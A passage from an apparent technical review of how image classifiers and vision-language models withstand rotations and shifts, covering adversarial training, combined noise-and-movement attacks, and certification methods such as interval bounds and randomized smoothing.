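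| Random movements | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% | 66.0% |
| Worst of 10 | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% | 76.1% |
| Worst of 10, up to 40° | 97.9% | 71.2% | 50.2% | 74.6% |
| Worst of 10, up to 40°, with voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% | 73.4% |
| ℓ∞ pixel changes | 1.2% | 6.0% | – | – |

On ImageNet, training with random rotations and translations lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points and barely improved accuracy under attack. Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under attack by 21 points without reducing accuracy on unaltered pictures. Voting helps mainly when the classifier already handles rotations and translations well. With the standard MNIST classifier, it lowered accuracy under attack from 26% to 19%.

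Training against pixel changes gave no useful protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST it made the classifier more vulnerable to shifts alone, with 34% accuracy compared with 90% for the standard classifier. A network can therefore be among the best by the norm-ball standard and still fail on nearly every digit when an attacker can shift it by up to 3 pixels and rotate it by up to 30°.

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang question the value of worst-of-10 training. In their test, one random transformation per training picture worked about as well and took a sixth of the computation. But they used a version of ImageNet with only 10 categories, and their baseline had no augmentation, not even the random cropping standard for ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet classifier without cropping scored 16.5% under grid search, so random movements doubled the accuracy in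 their experiment too, compared with that baseline. The two results conflict less than they seem to, although worst-of-10 training still has a clear lead on the full ImageNet.

### What the three numbers make possible

The main advantage of a parameter range is that a tester can search nearly all of it. For 10,000 test pictures, the grid needs 7.75 million classifications, which takes only modest computing. Pixel attacks can't be searched this way because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and trying just the lowest and highest permitted setting of each would take 2³⁰⁷² attempts, a 925-digit number. Testers of pixel defences therefore have to rely on gradient search, and a defence that merely confuses the gradients can look robust. Grid search avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients.

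For the same reason, the attacker needs little access to the classifier. Worst-of-10 sampling requires only ten queries per image and no knowledge of how the classifier works, yet it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20%.

A 30° tilt is also easier to picture than an LPIPS distance of 0.5. A company that mounts cameras on poles can estimate how far a pole might lean and set the range accordingly. Rotations and shifts happen even without an attacker, because people hold cameras crooked and objects are rarely in the exact centre of the frame, whereas few real processes add a carefully chosen number to every pixel.

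### What a fixed range costs

Later papers have mostly reused the same limits. Rowe and colleagues limit rotations to 30° and translations to 3 pixels because this is "consistent with prior work", and Sehwag and colleagues give 30° as their example of a rotation budget. Reusing the limits makes results easier to compare, but it adds no evidence that 30° is the right limit.

The choice of limits affects the scores because attacks tend to use rotations and translations at those limits. In the workshop version, Engstrom and colleagues combined the grid search with small pixel changes against an MNIST classifier trained on rotations of up to 40°, and most of the movements the grid search selected were at the extremes of the range. A limit of 25° or 35° would probably have given a different accuracy.

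The same range also applies to every image, though a tilt is more obvious in a seascape than in a picture of a pebble, and 30° is too much for some road signs. The rotation limit permits much more movement than the translation limit. In a 299-pixel ImageNet image, a 30° rotation moves a corner pixel by 109 pixels, and moves 92% of the image further than the 24 pixels that the translation limit allows in one direction.

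#### Traces of the transformation

A classifier may respond to the blur and filled corners that a rotation leaves, rather than to the rotation itself. Grid search on CIFAR-10 blurs pictures even without rotation, because a shift of 1.5 pixels averages neighbouring pixels.

Engstrom and colleagues found that a classifier's robustness depends partly on what fills the gaps left by moving a picture. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on randomly rotated and translated pictures with black corners had 60% accuracy under grid search when the gaps were black, but 41% when mirrored content filled them. Classifiers trained this way were also slightly more accurate on randomly moved pictures than on unaltered ones (68.6% against 66.0% on ImageNet), having seen hardly any upright, uncropped pictures in training.

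Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that filling the empty pixels with black makes the attack easy to detect on CIFAR-10. A defender could send any picture with black corners to a network trained on rotations, and everything else to a network trained on pixel noise. This would work well on the benchmark but fail against someone who tilts the camera, because the resulting photograph has no black corners.

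#### Changes outside the range

A range covers only the transformations it is defined for. Sehwag and colleagues tested how far robustness to one transformation carries over to others, using 24 transformations in five groups: geometric changes, noise, blur, brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. They set separate limits for each transformation to avoid degrading the picture, and each attack tried 50 random settings and used the worst.

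Training on one geometric change raised accuracy against the other geometric changes by an average of 10 percentage points on ImageNet. Training on one group of changes barely affected accuracy against other groups, with an average difference of −0.25 points. A network trained on all 24 kinds of change, with one chosen at random for each picture, had an average accuracy under attack of 50.0%, up from 21.4%. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 68.4% to 71.8%. But in a test on the 10-category set, a network trained on all the transformations had 0% accuracy against pixel changes of 2 brightness levels. An attacker can look for a change that the listed ranges don't cover.

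### Noise on top of movement

Engstrom and colleagues see combining pixel distances with rotations and shifts as a next step towards the "right" notion of similarity. The most direct way to combine them is to take the union of the two attacks, which lets an attacker use either pixel noise or rotations and shifts, but not both at once. Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one classifier can withstand both types of attack.

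They first proved that in a simple artificial problem it can't. Each "picture" in this problem has one strong feature, which usually matches the label (+1 or −1), and many weak ones, each of which matches it only slightly more often than chance. Take 10,000 weak features with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A classifier can use either kind of feature:

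- If it adds up the weak features, moving the picture does no harm because their order doesn't matter. But noise of 0.04 on each one turns the average of 200 into −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.
- If it reads the strong feature, noise of 0.04 hardly matters. But the attacker can move that feature elsewhere and put a weak one with the wrong sign in its place. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, there are 49 positions to choose from.

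Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier for this problem has an average error over the two attacks of at least one half minus a term that shrinks as the number of positions grows. Guessing gives an error of one half. They present the problem as an illustration and don't claim that photographs must behave this way.

The conflict was milder in the real networks tested. On CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 4 brightness levels, a network trained only on noise was 71.0% accurate against noise, and one trained only on rotations and translations was about 83% accurate against those. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, a single network could therefore reach 71.0% against an attacker free to choose either attack. Training on whichever attack was worse for each picture gave 65.7%. On MNIST, the accuracy without conflict would have been 91.4%, and the accuracy achieved was 83.8%.

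#### Both at once

An attacker can also move the picture and then add noise. Tramèr and Boneh allowed such mixtures but limited the total, so an attacker who uses 40% of the range of movement may use only 60% of the allowed noise. These combined attacks lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

Rowe and colleagues object that the shared budget restricts the attacker unreasonably, and allow the full range of movement followed by the full amount of noise. The objection is sound if the noise is too faint to see, because adding it then doesn't change how the picture looks. They say that the noise makes no visible difference to the moved pictures, but they rely on examples. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with noise of up to 8 brightness levels.

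| Trained on | Unaltered | Noise | Movement | Union | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Movement | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The worse of the two | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Both at once | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| All three, alternating | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

The third network looks robust to each attack separately, but its accuracy drops from 50% to 14% when they are combined. Alternating between noise, movement and the combination during training gave the best result against the combined attack, better than training on that attack alone. The true accuracies may be lower still, because the attack finds the worst movement before adding noise, and a different movement might leave the picture more vulnerable to noise.

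The workshop version of Engstrom and colleagues' work describes the combination as disproportionately strong. On a network trained against noise, noise alone lowered accuracy by 2%, random movements by 20%, and the two together by 40%. The later paper, however, says that the effects roughly add up. Rowe and colleagues' results suggest that the combined effect depends on how the network was trained. If the two losses added up, the alternating network would score 42% under the combined attack and the third network 43%. The alternating network comes fairly close at 35%, but the third falls far short.

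### Newer networks and shifts of one pixel

All of these scores come from old networks, and newer ones have been trained on far more images. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested whether training on more images fixes the problem. They used DINOv2, trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and an open version of CLIP, trained on two billion captioned images.

Their range was much smaller than 10% of the picture. They justified it by noting that when a camera turns very slightly, a column of pixels leaves the frame on one side and new scenery enters on the other. They imitated this by moving a 224-pixel cropping window within a 256-pixel picture, which leaves no black border and no blur. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stayed inside every window.

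The table shows how often the network's output stayed the same under every shift up to the stated size. The "nearest picture" is the most similar of 1,300 pictures from the same category, as measured by the network's internal features.

| Network | Accuracy | Same label, 1 pixel | Same label, 9 pixels | Same nearest picture, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older) | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% | 46.3% |
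| Open CLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 89.5% | 95.1% |

The paper's headline result is that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the output for about 40% of pictures. The output here is the nearest picture, which can change when two candidates are almost equally close. The label changed for only 6.5% of pictures with DINOv2 and 14.6% with CLIP. Even so, one pixel is a very small shift, which Ghildyal and Liu's experiment suggests most people would miss. They would be more likely to notice a shift of 9 pixels, which is 4% of the width.

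Shifman and Weiss's remedy is crop selection. Their program scores every 140-pixel window in the picture by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. If the picture shifts by a pixel, the same window usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same input. Even an arbitrary rule works, because the rule doesn't need to find the object. The method slightly reduces accuracy and gives less protection as shifts get larger.

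#### Patches and wrap-around shifts

DINOv2 and many other recent networks are vision transformers, which first cut a picture into a grid of square patches. A one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch, and only a shift by a whole patch makes the grid divide the picture in the same places again. Shifman and Weiss found that DINOv2's confidence in the right label rose and fell repeatedly as the picture moved, which they attribute to the patches. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a separate source of instability and averages the network's predictions over several positions of the grid.

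Other researchers change the network itself. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests a small vision transformer on cyclic shifts, in which the columns that leave on one side come back on the other. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% under the worst whole-pixel shift, while a redesigned version's fell only from 70.5% to 69.9%. Cyclic shifts simplify the mathematics because they lose no content, but cameras don't produce them. Shifman and Weiss found that, even with a network built to withstand cyclic shifts, a realistic one-pixel shift changed which picture was nearest for 10% of pictures.

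Rotation remains harder than translation. *What DINO saw* (2026) measures how well a simple classifier can outline objects using DINOv2's features, with a score of 1 for a perfect outline. The score was 0.762 for unaltered pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a 90° rotation, even though the researchers turned the features back before scoring them. A 90° rotation needs no interpolation and leaves no empty corners in a square picture, so blur and filling can't explain the drop. But 90° is three times the usual limit of 30°, so the result is weak evidence of how a 30° rotation would affect the score.

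### Vision-language models

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested several vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They rotated images by 30° in each direction, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off, and applied eight cyclic sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels. In one example, a model that had correctly recognized two monarch butterflies changed its answer to "no" after a shift of two pixels.

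The table shows how often an answer changed on NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs. The commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered only the first 560 questions.

| Model | One rotation | Either of 2 rotations | One shift | Any of 8 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7% | 14% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 16% | 27% | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8% | 17% | 6% | 17% |
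| GPT-4o | 8% | 15% | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 16% | 7% | 17% |

The commercial models were no more stable than the small open ones. Newer versions have since replaced both, so these numbers don't describe the best systems of late 2026. The problem may also vary with the task. The two rotations changed 26% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answers about documents but 14% of its answers to a general set of questions about pictures.

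Rotating or shifting an image can change the correct answer to a question about it. Some questions depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, and a cyclic shift can move an object from one edge of the picture to the other. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore had a language model sort the questions by whether rotation should matter, then tested rotations around the full circle in 30° steps. Answers changed more often for questions that depend on orientation, but many answers to the other questions changed too. Part of the instability is also ordinary uncertainty. Qwen was right 88% of the time when its answer stayed the same under every visual change, compared with 79% overall.

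Rosenfeld and colleagues call their changes benign and describe a two-pixel shift as barely visible, but they didn't test this on people. It is plausible that the shifts are hard to see. They shrank large pictures to 1,024 pixels, where 16 pixels is 1.6% of the width, about half the threshold measured with photographs. The same shift is easier to see in a smaller picture. A 30° rotation is obvious at any size, so "benign" can only mean that the right answer stays the same.

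*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tests Google's Gemma-3 with much larger rotations, from 45° to 270°. The model described a portrait differently depending on the angle, particularly the person's gender and mood. People also read upside-down faces poorly, so a change at 180° isn't clearly a fault of the model.

These tests of vision-language models use a few fixed angles and shifts, so they don't measure the worst case within a range. Accuracy in the worst case could be much lower. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had 61% accuracy on one random transformation and 3% on the worst of 775.

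## Proofs of robustness over a range of transformations

A grid search can prove that a classifier fails, because one wrong answer is enough, but it can't prove that the classifier is right at every angle, because even a very fine grid leaves gaps. Shifts by whole pixels are an exception, because a range of 3 pixels in each direction contains only 49 of them, and a classifier that is right on all 49 is proven robust over that range.

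For rotations, a certificate closes the gaps by limiting how much a picture can change between one angle and the next.

### The bounds on one pixel

Suppose a picture has a sharp vertical edge, with black pixels (0) up to and including the centre column and white pixels (1) to the right of it. When the picture turns by θ, the software fills the pixel 10 places above the centre from a point in the original picture that lies 10 sin θ pixels to the right of the centre column. With bilinear interpolation, the pixel's value is therefore 10 sin θ until it reaches 1.

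| Range of angles | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 1° | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1° to 2° | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 5° to 6° | 0.87 | 1 |
| 6° to 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 0° to 30° | 0 | 1 |

A 1° rotation moves the content at this distance by 0.17 pixels, so a pixel's value beside a vertical or horizontal edge changes by at most 0.17. Where edges run in both directions, the change can approach 0.25.

Over the full 30°, the bounds are 0 and 1, which allow the pixel any brightness. Bounds this loose allow many pictures that no rotation could produce, and no useful classifier gives every picture within the bounds the same label. Proof methods therefore split the range into small pieces and prove robustness on each one separately. If the proofs succeed on every piece, the classifier is robust over the whole range.

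### Passing the bounds through a network

Once each pixel has a lowest and a highest value, the same can be worked out for every unit in the network. A unit typically multiplies its inputs by weights w, adds them up and adds a constant b. If input i has midpoint m_i and half-width r_i, the unit's result lies in the interval

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i m_i+b\Big)\ \pm\ \sum_i |w_i|\,r_i$$

The network then usually replaces negative results with zero, so the same replacement is applied to both ends of the interval. Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for the score of each label. The proof succeeds on a piece if the lowest possible score for the right label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label.

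Intervals bound each pixel separately, even though pixels change together as the picture turns. Suppose two pixels rise in step from 0 to 0.17 over a 1° rotation, and a unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is 0 at every angle, but the computed interval is −0.17 to 0.17. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when no rotation in the range causes a misclassification.

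Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, reduced this loss with a program called DeepG. It bounds each pixel between two straight lines that depend on the angle:

$$\underline a\,\theta+\underline b\ \le\ p(\theta)\ \le\ \overline a\,\theta+\overline b$$

In the subtraction example, the lines for both pixels rise together, so they cancel almost exactly. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps and the upper line in the same way.

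1. It computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits the closest line that lies on or below all of them.
2. It works out how fast the gap between the pixel and the line can change. For the pixel 10 places above the centre, this is at most 0.175 per degree.
3. It lowers the line to allow for angles between the samples. If the samples are 0.1° apart, no angle is more than 0.05° from one of them, so lowering the line by 0.009 is enough.

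The third step supplies what a grid search lacks.

#### Making the proofs faster

The calculation is slow because DeepG solves a separate problem for every pixel. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) returned to plain intervals, which a graphics processor can compute very quickly, and made up for their looseness by splitting the range of transformations into many more pieces. They also trained networks to be easy to certify. Half of the final training loss comes from the worst scores that the intervals allow over a tiny, randomly chosen range of angles.

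Yang and colleagues certified their MNIST network against rotations of up to 30° on 94.2% of 10,000 digits. DeepG had certified 86% of 100 digits with an earlier network. Yang and colleagues conclude that training a network for certification works better than using more precise bounds.

More recent results weaken that conclusion. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's slow steps with formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. On an MNIST network without this special training, they also proved robustness for 86% of digits when they split the range into 6° pieces. With 1° pieces they reached 98%, which was every digit the network labelled correctly. DeepG also reached 98% with 1° pieces, but it took 211 seconds per digit, while the new version took 0.4. So the earlier gap came largely from the size of the pieces.

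*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bent lines instead of straight ones and is more precise for large pieces. With pieces of 6°, it certified 91% of digits but took 28 seconds per digit.

Special training still helps on CIFAR-10, mainly by improving ordinary accuracy. For rotations of up to 10°, Yang and colleagues certified 63.2% of pictures with a network that is 80.5% accurate on unaltered ones, while Cohen and colleagues certified 65% with one that is 74% accurate. The 65% figure comes from only 100 pictures and has a margin of about 9 points, so the certified shares are effectively equal. On the specially trained network, the interval method had to divide the rotation range into pieces of 0.0002°, or 100,000 pieces per picture.

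Training matters most when the bounds would otherwise be useless. Yang and colleagues also certified a network that predicts a steering angle from a road scene, for rotations of up to 2°. The bounds on the predicted angle were 180° apart with ordinary training and 5.4° apart on average with their training. The wide bounds mean only that this method can't rule out large changes in the ordinary network's steering when the camera tilts, not that such changes occur.

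### Random rotations and a majority vote

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with much larger networks. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) applies it to rotation angles. The smoothed classifier rotates the image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and returns the network's most common answer.

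Suppose that the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. If rotations combine perfectly, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every further turn smaller than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 30°, p_A = 0.841 and p_B = 0.159, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1, so r is 30°.

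The formula assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors. In this example, the network could be right for every random angle up to 30° and wrong for every larger one, which makes it right 84.1% of the time. If an attacker first turns the picture by 30°, all the random angles increase by 30°, and the network is right only half the time, which is the point where the vote could change.

The probabilities come from a sample of random copies, so the certificate holds with 99% confidence, not certainty. The random angles extend well beyond the certified range. With σ = 30°, about a third of the copies turn by more than 30°, and about 5% by more than 60°. These large rotations have little effect on the vote for ordinary objects but could make it wrong for symbols such as the plus sign.

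### Two digital rotations do not make one

The smoothing argument requires that rotating an image by the attacker's angle and then by a random angle give the same result as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles. Digital images don't meet this requirement because each rotation interpolates pixel values and blurs the image. For example, two rotations of 15° produce a slightly different image from one rotation of 30° (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020, *TSS*).

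Shifting a row of five pixels shows the size of the problem.

- The original row is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.
- One shift by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.
- A second shift by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25.
- A single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

The last two rows should be identical, but their ℓ2 distance is 0.61. This is the interpolation error.

Fischer and colleagues handle interpolation error with two layers of smoothing. The inner layer adds random noise to the pixels and takes a vote, so that pixel changes up to some ℓ2 size E provably don't change the classifier's answer. The outer layer takes a vote over random angles. If the interpolation error is smaller than E, the inner classifier gives the same answer for two successive rotations as for one rotation by the combined angle, and the formula for r applies. They used E = 0.45 for one set of MNIST results and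 0.55 for CIFAR-10, after blurring the images and masking their corners to reduce the error.

With two layers, certifying one MNIST digit takes about 2 million runs of the network, because it uses 200 random angles and 10,000 noisy copies of each. For ImageNet, even finding a reliable E took too much computation, so they estimated it from ten sampled angles at a time. They acknowledge that the ImageNet certificates therefore hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random.

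Leaving out the inner layer gives a quick defence without a proof. Against the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30°, this defence raised accuracy from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet.

#### Certifying a picture that may already be rotated

Most certificates start from a known original, such as an upright picture in a test set, but a classifier in use receives a picture that someone may already have rotated. For pixel noise, this makes no difference. If every picture within distance r of the received one has the same label, so does the original, because it is within that distance. This reasoning fails for rotations because turning the received picture back doesn't restore the original exactly.

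Fischer and colleagues therefore calculate bounds on every original that could have produced the received picture. They also present a method that needs less computation, using an error bound measured on the training pictures that should hold for nearly all new ones. With this method, they certified that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated MNIST digits had the same, correct label as their originals. The certified accuracies from DeepG and its successors estimate how often a classifier will withstand rotation, but they don't guarantee that it has done so on a particular received picture.

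### A grid with its gaps covered

Li and colleagues smooth over random shifts to certify shifts, but for rotations they use a different method. They start with a grid of angles, as in a grid search, and add random noise to the pixels of each rotated copy. The vote over noisy copies gives each grid picture a norm ball within which the answer can't change. Writing α_i for the grid angles and R for the smallest of the radii, the certificate holds if

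$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_i\ \|T_\alpha x-T_{\alpha_i}x\|_2 < R$$

Every rotated image in the range must lie within R of the image at some grid angle. To check this, they sample angles in each gap between grid angles and bound how fast the distance can change between samples, much as DeepG does for single pixels. In one CIFAR-10 setting, they used 556 grid angles and 200 points in each gap.

The radii are small. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, R is 1.16, far less than the distances that Sharif and colleagues measured for rotated photographs. A single norm ball of a useful size can't reach a 30° rotation, but a chain of small balls along the path of rotated images can.

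On ImageNet, the method certified rotations of up to 30° for 30.4% of pictures. The noise lowered the smoothed network's accuracy on unaltered pictures to 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed network was 37.8% accurate and the ordinary one 37.0%, so the proof brought almost no practical gain in accuracy. Doubling the noise lowered the certified share to 20.0%.

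A proof and an attack together bound a network's true worst-case accuracy. For the smoothed ImageNet network, it lies between the 30.4% that the proof guarantees and the 37.8% measured under attack. On CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 30°, the range is 63.6% to 69.2%.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

The table compares the methods' certified accuracy for rotations alone and their approximate time per image. The interval results come from Yang and colleagues, the linear bounds from Cohen and colleagues, the random angles from Fischer and colleagues, and the covered grid from Li and colleagues.

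| Pictures and range | Intervals | Linear bounds | Random angles | Covered grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 94.2%, 0.0005 s | 98%, 0.4 s | 90%, 74 s | 97.4% even for ±50°, under 100 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 63.2%, 0.5 s | 65%, 1.9 s | 37%, 144 s | 70.6%, under 200 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | – | – | 22%, 174 s | 63.6%, under 200 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, ±5° | 17.4%, 1 s | 18%, 3.7 s | – | – |
| ImageNet, ±30° | – | – | – | 30.4%, 200–2,000 s |

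The networks, computers and numbers of test pictures differ, so small differences between the results mean little. Tiny ImageNet has small pictures in 200 categories. The network in the 18% result was not trained for rotations, and the interval method reached at most 10% on it before running out of memory. Proofs without random sampling have become hundreds of times faster, but these results still cover only small pictures and, for photographs, rotations of up to 10°.

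Proving robustness to rotations and shifts together is harder because the numbers of pieces multiply. Cohen and colleagues used pieces of 1° for rotation and 0.2 of a pixel for shifts. At those sizes, Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST range of up to 30° either way and up to 3 pixels in each direction needs 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 pieces. If each piece took as long as one in Cohen and colleagues' test of shifts, checking one digit would take about 12 minutes.

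*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) takes another approach to combined transformations and large ImageNet networks. It searches the range of transformation parameters for the worst case, concentrating on regions where the network might do worst. The search converges to the true worst case in the limit, but if it stops early, it gives a proof only if we know how fast the network's output can change. The paper reports that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust, and that adding layers helps more than widening them.

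#### Other movements of the camera

Recent work has extended certificates to movements that can't be described by rotating an image within its plane. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of perspective, using networks from a verification competition. The table shows how many cases it certified when the camera turned by up to 5° in one direction.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
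|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Only roll simply rotates the picture, and it was by far the easiest to certify. A certificate for rotations would therefore cover only part of what happens when a pole-mounted camera leans. The zeros for traffic signs are partly due to those tests timing out 178 times.

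*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) verifies networks that control a system from camera images, where several objects in view may move in different ways. Among smoothing methods, *GSmooth* (2022) extends certificates to transformations too complex for the methods of Fischer, Li and their colleagues.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one classifier, one kind of transformation and one range, so a proof for rotations up to 30° gives no assurance at 31°. It also depends on how the software fills in pixels. A proof for bilinear interpolation with black corners doesn't carry over to a sharper resampling method or to mirrored corners. Such a proof also doesn't strictly cover a photograph from a tilted camera, since the camera records the scene directly instead of resampling a stored picture. Li and colleagues black out everything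 outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, so their rotation certificates cover only that disc and leave out about a fifth of a square picture.

The proof assumes a given range of transformations, and it can be valid even if that range is badly chosen. For the "keep left" road sign, a certificate for rotations of up to 30° in either direction would guarantee the same answer even when the arrow is closer to "turn left". Experiments on people are still needed to determine whether a range matches what they consider similar.

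### Certificates for perceptual metrics

For the LPIPS ball, Laidlaw and colleagues report accuracy under attack, which doesn't prove robustness. The methods for rotations don't transfer easily, because a rotation has one parameter whose range a program can split into pieces, while an image in an LPIPS ball can vary in as many ways as it has pixel values. Enclosing the LPIPS ball in a norm ball doesn't work well either, because LPIPS barely responds to some large pixel changes, and the norm ball would have to be large enough to include them. LipSim's guarantee covers the metric itself, but not how a classifier behaves throughout the metric's ball.

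A proof is possible in principle if the classifier uses only the features that LPIPS compares. Suppose the right label's score exceeds every other label's by at least m, and that none of these gaps can change by more than K per unit of LPIPS distance. The predicted label then can't change within a distance of m/K, so m = 1 and K = 2 would certify a bound of 0.5. The hard part is building an accurate classifier whose scores change that slowly. The certificate would also cover any very different pictures that LPIPS wrongly places within the bound.
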